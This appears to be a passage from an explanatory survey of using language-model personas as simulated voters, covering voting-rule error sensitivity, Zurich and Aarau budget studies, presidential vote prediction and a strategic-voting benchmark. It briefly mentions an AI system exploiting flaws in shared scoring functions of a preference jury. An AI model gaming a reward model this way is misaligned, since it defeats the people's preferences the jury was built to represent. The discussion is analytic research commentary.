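The playground beats every other proposal by 55 to 45, so Kemeny's rule puts it first. With φ at 0.25, the model reverses the playground and the market for 20 percent of the first camp, who rank the two next to each other. It almost never reverses them for the second camp, who rank them at opposite ends. The playground's simulated share against the market falls to 44 percent, as in the earlier example of one-sided errors, and the market becomes the Kemeny winner. The model still predicts about 94 percent of all pairwise comparisons correctly. The market would also win in the simulation if the playground's actual majority were anything up to 62 percent.

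Borda barely notices. The market's average score falls from 8.45 to about 8.2 and the playground's from 4.95 to about 4.9.

This is consistent with the earlier result that Kemeny's rule gives the most likely correct ranking when votes are noisy reports of a single true order. The noise is the same in both cases, but when all voters are trying to report the same order, they are equally likely to get a given pair wrong, and the majority still ranks it correctly. Here each voter has their own true order and is more likely to get a pair wrong the closer together they rank the two options. If the majority has a slight preference and the minority a strong one, most of the errors will be in the majority's votes.

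The theorem is a good argument for using Borda in the food bank, where Kahng and colleagues adopted it, but a weaker one for replacing Kemeny's rule elsewhere. In the example, Borda elects the market with or without errors, against the wishes of 55 percent of residents. A city that thinks the majority should prevail would not benefit from that consistency. Kahng and colleagues also note that their two results aren't directly comparable, because gaps in Borda scores and pairwise margins measure different things.

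The negative result also only shows that a reversal can happen. The experiments, with 100 voters and 40 options, confirmed that Borda reversals become rare as the gap in scores grows. They didn't test Kemeny's rule on the same ballots, so it is still unclear how often Kemeny's rule would fail on realistic electorates.

### Whether the assumptions fit personas

The proof for Borda multiplies the probabilities of error across voters, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Some of the food bank's errors are plausibly independent, because each model learned from one person's choices, so a quirk in one person's data doesn't affect anyone else's model. But all the models used the same seven features. If many voters cared about something else, such as whether a pantry had a refrigerator, their models would tend to make similar errors.

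Personas run on a single language model fit the assumption of independent errors much less well. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the guarantee for a thousand voters no longer applies, and a simulation of that size may be only about as reliable as one with ten independent voters.

The noise model also assumes that small misplacements are much more common than large ones. A language model that caricatures people can break this assumption, and then Kemeny's rule may do better than Borda. Suppose 55 residents rank the playground first, the market second and a garden third, and 45 rank the market first, the playground second and the garden third. The playground wins under both rules, with 155 Borda points to the market's 145. Then suppose the model exaggerates the disagreement and puts the playground last on all 45 ballots of the market's supporters. The playground's Borda score falls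 to 110, so the market wins. The Kemeny ranking doesn't change, because 55 of the 100 simulated residents still prefer the playground to each alternative.

The safer rule therefore depends on the model's typical mistakes. Borda is less sensitive when the model confuses options that a voter ranks close together, and Kemeny is less sensitive when the model orders the leading options correctly but exaggerates the distance between them. Neither rule helps much if the model ranks the market too high on every ballot.

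### Predictions that people can overrule

The Habermas machine of Tessler and colleagues uses predicted ballots only to choose four finalists, and people cast the final vote. It chooses the finalists with Schulze's rule. When the majorities form a cycle, this rule compares two options by the chains of majority wins linking them, and each chain is as strong as its narrowest win.

Schulze's rule belongs to the family that Kahng and colleagues found vulnerable, but a more basic problem is that even independent errors have little chance to average out in a group this small. Suppose three of five members prefer one draft to another, and the model predicts each member's preference correctly 80 percent of the time. The predicted majority is then right only 65 percent of the time. If four of the five agree, it is right 85 percent of the time.

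Because people rank the finalists themselves, prediction errors do harm mainly when they keep a good draft out of the final four. Even then, the harm is small if the contest was close, because the two drafts would have had almost equal support. A city that publishes the simulated result directly has no final human ranking to check it.

### Adaptive juries

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a form of virtual democracy for AI systems whose users' values change over time. The developer first learns a small set of scoring functions that capture the main ways people's preferences differ, then models each person as a list of weights on these functions. When the AI system faces a contested question, it generates several responses, a jury of these personal models ranks them, and a voting rule picks one. As values change, the developer recruits new people, asks each a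 few questions and fits new weights, without retraining the scoring functions.

In the proof of concept, the estimated models put 86 to 91 percent of pairs of responses in the same order as the jurors' true preferences, a Kendall's tau of 0.72 to 0.82. But the jurors were simulated. Freedman drew them from plausible distributions of moral weights that he wrote down for the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. The sixteenth-century distribution, for example, had a traditionalist majority and a reformist minority. Each juror had six weights, for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Claude Opus 5 wrote the responses.

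The agreement figures therefore show that the method can recover weights from a juror's choices when those choices follow a weighted sum of six known features. They are little evidence of how well it would predict people, whose preferences may not have that form. Freedman calls the simulated jurors a coarse proxy and plans to use historical polls instead.

The experiment is more informative about voting rules. This table gives the winning response for juries of 30 drawn equally from the three centuries. Each number labels a response, and each percentage is the share of 200 randomly drawn juries that elected it.

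| Question | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 (55%) | 6 (67%) | 8 (66%) | 8 (66%) |
| Marriage | 4 (47%) | 4 (41%) | 6 (70%) | 6 (80%) |
| Witchcraft | 3 (63%) | 3 (88%) | 3 (93%) | 3 (81%) |

Instant runoff is the single-winner version of the transferable vote. On two of the three questions, one response won under the rules that depend on first places, while another won under Borda and Copeland. The winner also depends on who is drawn for the jury. On the marriage question, the most common winner under instant runoff won in only 41 percent of the draws, so a simulation could easily miss it even if it predicted every ballot correctly.

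Freedman suggests that the choice of rule may matter more for diverse juries, since the rules agreed in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The twentieth-century jurors agreed with one another barely more than the mixed jurors did, but all four rules still elected the same response on every question. The rules disagreed on two questions for the twenty-first-century jurors, who were much more alike.

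Freedman also argues that a diverse jury would dilute flaws in any one juror's model, making the system harder for an AI to exploit. This should work for errors in individual weights, but it wouldn't work for a flaw in the scoring functions, which all the jurors' models share. If the function for care gave high scores to answers that merely sounded kind, all the jurors who valued care would favour those answers.

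Her bound on how far a jury's values can be from the population's has a similar implication. It is the sum of the average error in the jurors' estimated preferences, the error from having a limited number of jurors, and the error from using jurors recruited in earlier periods. Recruiting more jurors in each period generally shrinks the second term. The first is an average over jurors, so adding jurors doesn't shrink it unless the developer also improves the predictions, for example by asking each juror more questions.

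## Elections held with both human and simulated voters

Theory can identify which errors would change a result, but researchers need human ballots on the same options to find out which errors models make. The earliest detailed comparison reran a budgeting experiment with students in Zurich. A larger comparison covers a real budget vote in Aarau, Switzerland, and three US presidential elections.

### Students and models in Zurich

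*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) started from an online experiment in which 180 university students voted on how to spend CHF 60,000 on city projects. The 24 projects covered every combination of four districts, three themes (nature, culture and transport) and two prices (CHF 5,000 and CHF 10,000). The students voted in four ways: approving any number of projects, approving exactly five, distributing ten points, and ranking a top five.

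The researchers gave the same list and voting instructions to 180 simulated voters run on GPT-4 Turbo and 180 run on LLaMA-2. In some runs, each simulated voter had a persona based on one student's survey answers. The persona included the student's district, their interest in each theme, and how much district, theme and cost mattered to them. This table gives the results for ballots with exactly five approvals.

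| Simulated voters | Kendall's tau with the students' collective ranking | Average overlap with a student's ballot |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA-2 with personas | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 with personas | 0.54 | 0.30 |

Overlap is the number of projects on both ballots divided by the number on at least one of them. Two ballots that share two of their five projects have an overlap of 0.25, and random ballots average about 0.13, so LLaMA-2 without personas did little better than chance. GPT-4 with personas did best, but it typically agreed with a student on only two or three projects out of five. Its collective ranking put about 23 percent of project pairs in a different order from the students' ranking. Some of this difference could also occur between groups of people, but when the students switched ballot types, their own rankings had an average tau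 of 0.81, so only about 10 percent of pairs changed order.

Without personas, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport projects, especially cycling. Yang and colleagues suspect that it relied on a stereotype of students. LLaMA-2 preferred cheap projects and ones for children. Personas reduced these biases but introduced another. The students gave about half of their votes to projects in their own district or favourite theme, while GPT-4 with personas gave a larger share. GPT-4 based its votes almost entirely on the interests described in the persona, whereas a student who cares most about transport may still vote for a park across town because other people need it.

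Asking the models to reason about their preferences before voting made no significant difference to how well their ballots matched the students'.

### Temperature, list order and ballot type

The ballots of GPT-4's simulated voters were also too similar to one another. Without personas, the average difference between two ballots (one minus their overlap) was 0.44 at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increased it to 0.67, while tau with the students' ranking fell only from 0.39 to 0.37. Still higher temperatures made the votes more random and less like the students', which Yang and colleagues describe as a trade-off between diversity and accuracy.

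The small fall in tau offers limited reassurance because random variation affects all projects similarly, so it can make individual ballots differ without changing the collective order much. A proportional rule designed to give each faction its share would base those shares on noise.

List order had a larger effect. Reversing the list reshuffled LLaMA-2's collective ranking, with a reported tau of −0.2. GPT-4 was less affected by the reversed list, but when the researchers kept the original order and reversed only the projects' identification numbers, some of its lowest-ranked projects rose to the top. Neither model's votes simply favored the projects at the start of the list. Each simulated voter gave a plausible reason for its choices, so reading individual ballots would not have revealed the problem.

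People are also sensitive to the order of options, but the Zurich experiment didn't measure how sensitive its human voters were, so it can't show that the models were more so. A designer can reduce this bias by randomizing the order and numbering of the projects for each simulated voter. Position effects would then mostly cancel out instead of pushing all 180 ballots the same way.

The type of ballot mattered more for the models than for the students. Across the four types, GPT-4's collective rankings had an average tau of 0.71 with one another, and LLaMA-2's had 0.45. When allowed to approve any number of projects, students chose from 2 to all 24, while GPT-4 usually chose about five. LLaMA-2 often distributed more than its ten points.

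Both models are now old. *CrowdLLM* (Lin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reuses the Zurich data and reports better consistency and more diversity. For each simulated voter, a language model produces a reference decision, a second, smaller generative model produces a personal bias, and the system combines the two into a ballot. The improvement is useful to anyone building a simulated electorate, but it is weak evidence that language models have become better at producing varied votes, because the second model supplies much of the variation.

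### A real budget vote in Aarau

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, which appeared in the journal EPJ Data Science in 2026, compared human and simulated ballots in 363 simulated elections. The human ballots came from three sources:

- Survey responses from 17,010 voters in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections, with two candidates each.
- A survey in Aarau, in which 3,314 people voted on five hypothetical projects.
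- Aarau's participatory budgeting vote of 2023, in which residents chose among 33 real projects with a budget of CHF 50,000. The comparison used the 505 voters who had also answered the survey.

In the real Aarau vote, each person distributed ten points among at least three projects. The researchers converted these ballots into single choices and approvals, and tested scores from 1 to 5 in the survey. They used six language models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. They also used a small neural network trained on the voters' characteristics. The most detailed Aarau personas included the types of project the person supported and the groups they wanted to benefit.

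List order had less effect than in Zurich. Changing it usually didn't affect which projects the models selected, although Llama 3 selected two more projects on average when given the original order. The comparison with Zurich is loose because the temperature was at most 0.4.

The models' choices still depended on the ballot type. A simulated voter's choices on different ballot types agreed 69 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 97 percent for human voters. The human figure is inflated because the researchers derived the single-choice and approval ballots in the real vote from the points voters had already given, which left little room for disagreement. Llama 3 had the highest agreement of the language models, but partly because it kept choosing from a small set of projects.

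Majumdar and colleagues measured how often a simulated ballot and a human one put the same option ahead in a pair, which they call consistency. It averaged 84.5 percent in the presidential elections, 28 percent for the five hypothetical projects and 5.7 percent for the 33 real ones.

Much of this decline occurs because chance agreement is lower when there are more projects. A coin toss matches half of all votes between two candidates, but a ballot that supports three of 33 projects at random should match only about 8.5 percent of the pairs that a human ballot orders. As reported, the simulated Aarau ballots did worse than random, which is hard to believe because the models knew what kinds of project each person liked. The researchers may have divided the matches by a larger number of pairs, but their description doesn't make this clear. Either way, the models predicted individual ballots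 poorly. The neural network predicted both ballots and results slightly better than the language models did, much as a regression had predicted survey answers better than personas.

### Why proportional rules were more stable

Three rules turned the Aarau ballots into a list of funded projects. The usual method, utilitarian greedy, goes through the projects from most votes to fewest and funds each one that fits in the remaining budget. The method of equal shares, which Aarau used, divides the budget equally among voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Phragmén's rule, like equal shares, is a proportional method.

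The simulated results under equal shares and Phragmén's rule had an average consistency of 69.9 percent with the human results. Majumdar and colleagues report that this was 31.6 percent higher than under the greedy method. Consistency between results is measured on pairs of one funded and one unfunded project.

The costs of the Aarau projects help explain the difference. With CHF 50,000 and 505 voters, each voter controls about CHF 99. A memorial project that costs CHF 500 needs only six supporters who haven't spent their shares elsewhere, while a water playground that costs CHF 25,000 needs 253. Simulated ballots can misrepresent the memorial's popularity badly and still give it six supporters. Under the greedy method, a small error in the playground's vote total can determine whether the playground gets half the budget, which would leave many small projects without funding.

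Majumdar and colleagues give essentially this explanation. They also found that equal shares kept about 83 percent of its winners when they removed 80 percent of the human voters at random, with no AI involved. So the rule is stable under many kinds of disturbance, not only biased simulated ballots.

The stability of equal shares makes a matching result weaker evidence that the simulated voters resemble the human ones. A rule that always funded the cheapest projects, whatever the ballots contained, would be perfectly resilient to bad simulated voters, but only because no votes could affect the result. Equal shares is much better than such a rule, since projects without supporters get nothing.

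### What "resilient" means

The simulated results in Aarau were similar to the residents' results but not the same. On average, they matched 69.9 percent of the pairs of a winning and a losing project, which is compatible with several of the residents' winning projects wrongly losing their funding. For example, if a rule funds 7 of 33 projects and the simulation gets two of the seven wrong, five winners and 24 losers are still correct, so the simulation matches 5 × 24 = 120 of the 182 pairs, or 66 percent. If a rule funds 17 projects and the simulation again gets two wrong, it matches 77 percent.

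The example also shows a bias in the comparison. When two rules make the same number of mistakes, the one that funds more projects scores higher, and equal shares funds many more projects than the greedy method. To account for this, Majumdar and colleagues repeated the comparison, counting only the most popular equal-shares winners, up to the number of projects the greedy method had funded. Equal shares' advantage fell from 31.6 to 22.8 percent but remained statistically significant. They advise caution in comparing the two rules' stability.

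Consistency also doesn't measure fair representation, which is the main reason to use a proportional rule. Aarau's list included a gathering for people over 70 and several football projects. If a simulation replaced the gathering with another football project and got the other 16 of 17 winners right, its consistency would be 88 percent, even though older residents might have lost the only project they cared about. Replacing one football project with another would give the same score, but hardly any group would be worse off.

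Researchers could test representation by using the human ballots to calculate how much of the budget would go to projects that each voter supported under the simulated list of winners. They could then compare the results for older people, tenants or any other group with those under the human list. A simulation could pass this test with a different list of winners, because two lists can serve the same groups equally well.

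### Filling in for absent voters in Aarau

Pournaras's argument for representing abstainers relies on experiments of this kind. Majumdar and colleagues identified voters who seemed likely to abstain because of low political engagement, low digital skills or low trust in institutions. They removed some of these voters' ballots, which changed the result, and then measured how much of the change was reversed by adding simulated ballots in their place. For example, if removing ballots reduced consistency with the original result from 100 to 80 percent and adding simulated ones raised it to 90 percent, the simulated ballots would have reversed half the loss.

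Simulated ballots restored more of the result when they replaced voters with low engagement, low digital skills or low trust than when they replaced randomly chosen voters. Under the method of equal shares, replacing 94 of the 126 voters with low engagement recovered up to 50 percent more of the lost consistency than random replacement did. The advantage was about 40 percent for voters with low digital skills and 25 percent for those with low trust. After adjusting for the number of winners, recovery was 6.7 percent higher under the proportional rules than under the greedy method.

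These percentages describe small numbers of projects. Under equal shares, simulated ballots for voters with low digital skills corrected three mistakes in the list of winners. Those for voters with low engagement corrected two, and those for voters with low trust corrected three. For random groups of the same size, the averages were 2.2, 1.3 and 2.4. The average advantage over random groups was 0.7 of a project under equal shares and 0.5 under the greedy method. In the survey with five projects, equal shares gave the same result with or without the likely abstainers, so the simulated ballots had no mistakes to correct.

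When the researchers replaced absent voters from one district at a time, simulation did worse than the random comparison in 2 of 17 districts under equal shares and in 7 under the greedy method.

A more serious limitation is that all of the "abstainers" had voted in Aarau and completed surveys before and after the vote. People who ignore a budget vote altogether probably differ from even the least engaged people who answer two surveys about it. They also haven't supplied the detailed preferences that the personas needed, and removing those preferences from the prompt caused the largest fall in consistency, 18.1 percent. The experiment is better evidence about voters who usually take part but miss one election, as in the committee with artificial delegates.

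### The right winner and the wrong margin

Presidential elections are much easier for a model because there are only two main candidates and its training data contains a lot about party politics. In the ANES survey data that Majumdar and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini both produced the same winner as the respondents in all three elections, but the winner's lead in percentage points was often far from the real one.

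| Election | Survey respondents | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 17.8 | 30.3 | 25.6 |
| 2016 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 8.8 |
| 2020 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 5.3 |

The models picked the same winners as the respondents partly because the leads among respondents were large. Both models were off by 10 points on the lead at least once, and an error of that size would reverse many real elections.

Correcting one election with the errors from another would also be risky. GPT-4o mini overestimated the lead by an average of 6.3 points in 2012 and 2016. Subtracting that from its 2020 figure would put the candidate who led by 16 points among the respondents 1 point behind. A human reference sample therefore needs to come from the election being simulated.

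The problem persists in newer models. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) tested how well Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B predicted the votes of ANES respondents in the same three elections. Each model received a person's race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, then chose between the two main candidates. The researchers compared that choice with the person's reported vote.

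For 2020, Claude and Llama each predicted about 85 percent of the 5,141 votes correctly. Claude's estimate of the overall vote share was off by 3.1 points and Llama's by 1.4. The errors were much larger for some groups. Both models overestimated the Democratic share among Native American voters, a group of only 89, by about 14 points. For Black voters, the error was within 1 point.

Errors by gender were more consistent across elections than errors by race. Claude underestimated the Democratic share among men by 8.5 to 10.6 points in every election and overestimated it among women by 3.3 to 8.6 points. The simulated gap between men and women was about three times the real one. Both models also overestimated Republican support among voters without education beyond high school in every election.

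A simulation that is accurate for a whole electorate can be inaccurate when it represents only the people who didn't vote. In 2020, Claude's Democratic share was 10.6 points too low for men and 3.5 points too high for women. These errors partly cancel in a national total, which is why it looks accurate. But if delegates filled in for a group of absent voters that was 80 percent male, and the same errors applied, the group's Democratic share would be almost 8 points too low.

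### Attempts to correct the group errors

Asking each model five times and taking its most common answer didn't help. Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99 percent of voters, so it repeated its mistakes.

Qi and colleagues then instructed the model not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community. This increased Claude's largest racial error from 5.1 to 14.0 points in 2012 and from 12.4 to 25.8 in 2020. The wording implies that members of a community share a preference, which may have encouraged the model to stereotype them. A longer prompt that separated individual factors from community representation was less harmful. It improved some of Llama's results, but mainly by shifting all groups towards the Democrats in elections where Llama had made every group too Republican.

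Changing Llama's internal activations directly also moved almost everyone in one direction. Its overall error for 2020 rose from 1.4 to 6.6 points.

Removing information from the profiles worked better. The table gives the largest error for any group, in percentage points, before and after the researchers removed one characteristic. For example, the gender row compares errors for men and women with and without gender in the profile.

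| Characteristic removed | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 12.4 → 18.5 | 13.6 → 12.4 |
| Gender | 10.7 → 6.2 | 4.9 → 3.8 |
| Education | 10.9 → 3.9 | 6.3 → 7.2 |

Removing gender helped both models, while removing education helped only Claude. The changes didn't significantly reduce individual accuracy. Without gender, Claude's simulated gap between men and women fell from 3.6 to 1.3 times the real one, presumably because ideology and the other details already captured much of the difference.

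Removing race from the personas raised the average error across racial groups by about 40 percent for both models. The Democratic share Claude produced for Black voters went from nearly correct to 18.5 points too low. A city that removed race from its personas to make them fairer could misrepresent the voters it wanted to protect.

These results do not give a general rule for which details to include in the profiles. The researchers could identify the harmful details only because they knew how people had voted, and different details were harmful for two models given the same profiles.

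### Predictions made before the vote

All of these comparisons used votes that had already taken place, so leaked results or prompts chosen with hindsight could have helped the models. This concern is smaller for individual survey respondents' ballots than for national totals, and probably smaller still for a budget vote in Aarau.

The studies of US elections also included only people who reported voting. A forecaster has to predict who will turn out, and a model that correctly predicted everyone's favourite candidate could still pick the wrong winner if it got turnout wrong. Qi and colleagues also excluded third-party votes, which can decide a close race.

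Reproducing the correct winner in several places can be weak evidence that a simulation is accurate. Donald Trump won all seven swing states in the 2024 US presidential election, so a simulation with a modest bias towards him would match all seven, as would one that ignored the differences between the states. The seven matches are closer to one success than to seven independent ones. A better test would compare simulated and actual vote shares in each state, and how they changed since 2020.

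Elections with many parties and languages seem harder to simulate. Qi and colleagues describe a study of the 2024 European Parliament elections by Leah von der Heyde and colleagues, which found that the accuracy of simulated votes varied substantially between countries and languages. An average across countries could therefore look accurate even if the simulation failed completely in one of them.

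To show convincingly that simulated voters can forecast an election, researchers would have to publish their turnout assumptions and predicted vote shares before it takes place. They would then have to compare the forecast with ordinary polls and with a simple prediction that each area will vote as it did last time.

### Sincere and strategic ballots

Even a model that correctly predicts every voter's preferences can mispredict their ballots, because people sometimes vote strategically. Among the nine voters from the earlier example (four ABC, three BCA and two CAB), A and B tie under Borda with ten points each. If the city breaks ties in favour of B, one of the ABC voters can make A win by submitting ACB instead, which lowers B's score to nine.

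If the human voters are sincere and one simulated voter is strategic, the two electorates elect different winners even though the model correctly predicts everyone's true preferences. The simulation can also miss the result if the simulated voters are sincere and the human voters are strategic. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the model predicted people's preferences wrongly. Two errors could also cancel and produce the same winner.

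In the Aarau comparison, residents cast ballots in a real election, where some may have avoided projects they thought had no chance, while the prompts asked which projects a person with a given profile would prefer. Differences between the human and simulated votes could therefore come from strategic voting or from the model's errors in predicting preferences. To separate the two, researchers could ask both people and models for a sincere ranking, then ask them to vote under the same rule with the same information about other voters.

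*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether models vote strategically. The test contains 600 elections, each with five voters, three to five candidates and one of five voting rules. The model receives one voter's true preferences and the other four ballots. A program tries every ballot the model could submit, at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approvals, and records which ones would produce a winner the voter likes better. Such a ballot exists in exactly half of the elections.

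The test measures how often a model finds a profitable misreport and how often it misreports when it has nothing to gain. It also compares four prompts, which ask for a sincere vote, ask for the best possible result, stress the importance of honest voting, or tell the model that it is an expert in voting theory. The paper gives baselines but no results for language models. A random ballot is a profitable misreport in 22 percent of the elections where one exists, and a misreport in 93 percent of the elections where no misreport is profitable.

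Under plurality, the second measure can count copying errors as misreporting without cause. The test requires a full ranking although only first place counts, so the measure would include a model that keeps its true first choice but accidentally swaps the last two candidates. Researchers would have to separate such errors from failed attempts at strategy.

The test also has one model vote against four fixed ballots, whereas a simulated electorate might contain a thousand voters that run on the same model and reason alike. In the Borda example, burying B works for one ABC voter. If all four ABC voters do it, A gets ten points, B six and C eleven, so C, their least preferred option, wins.
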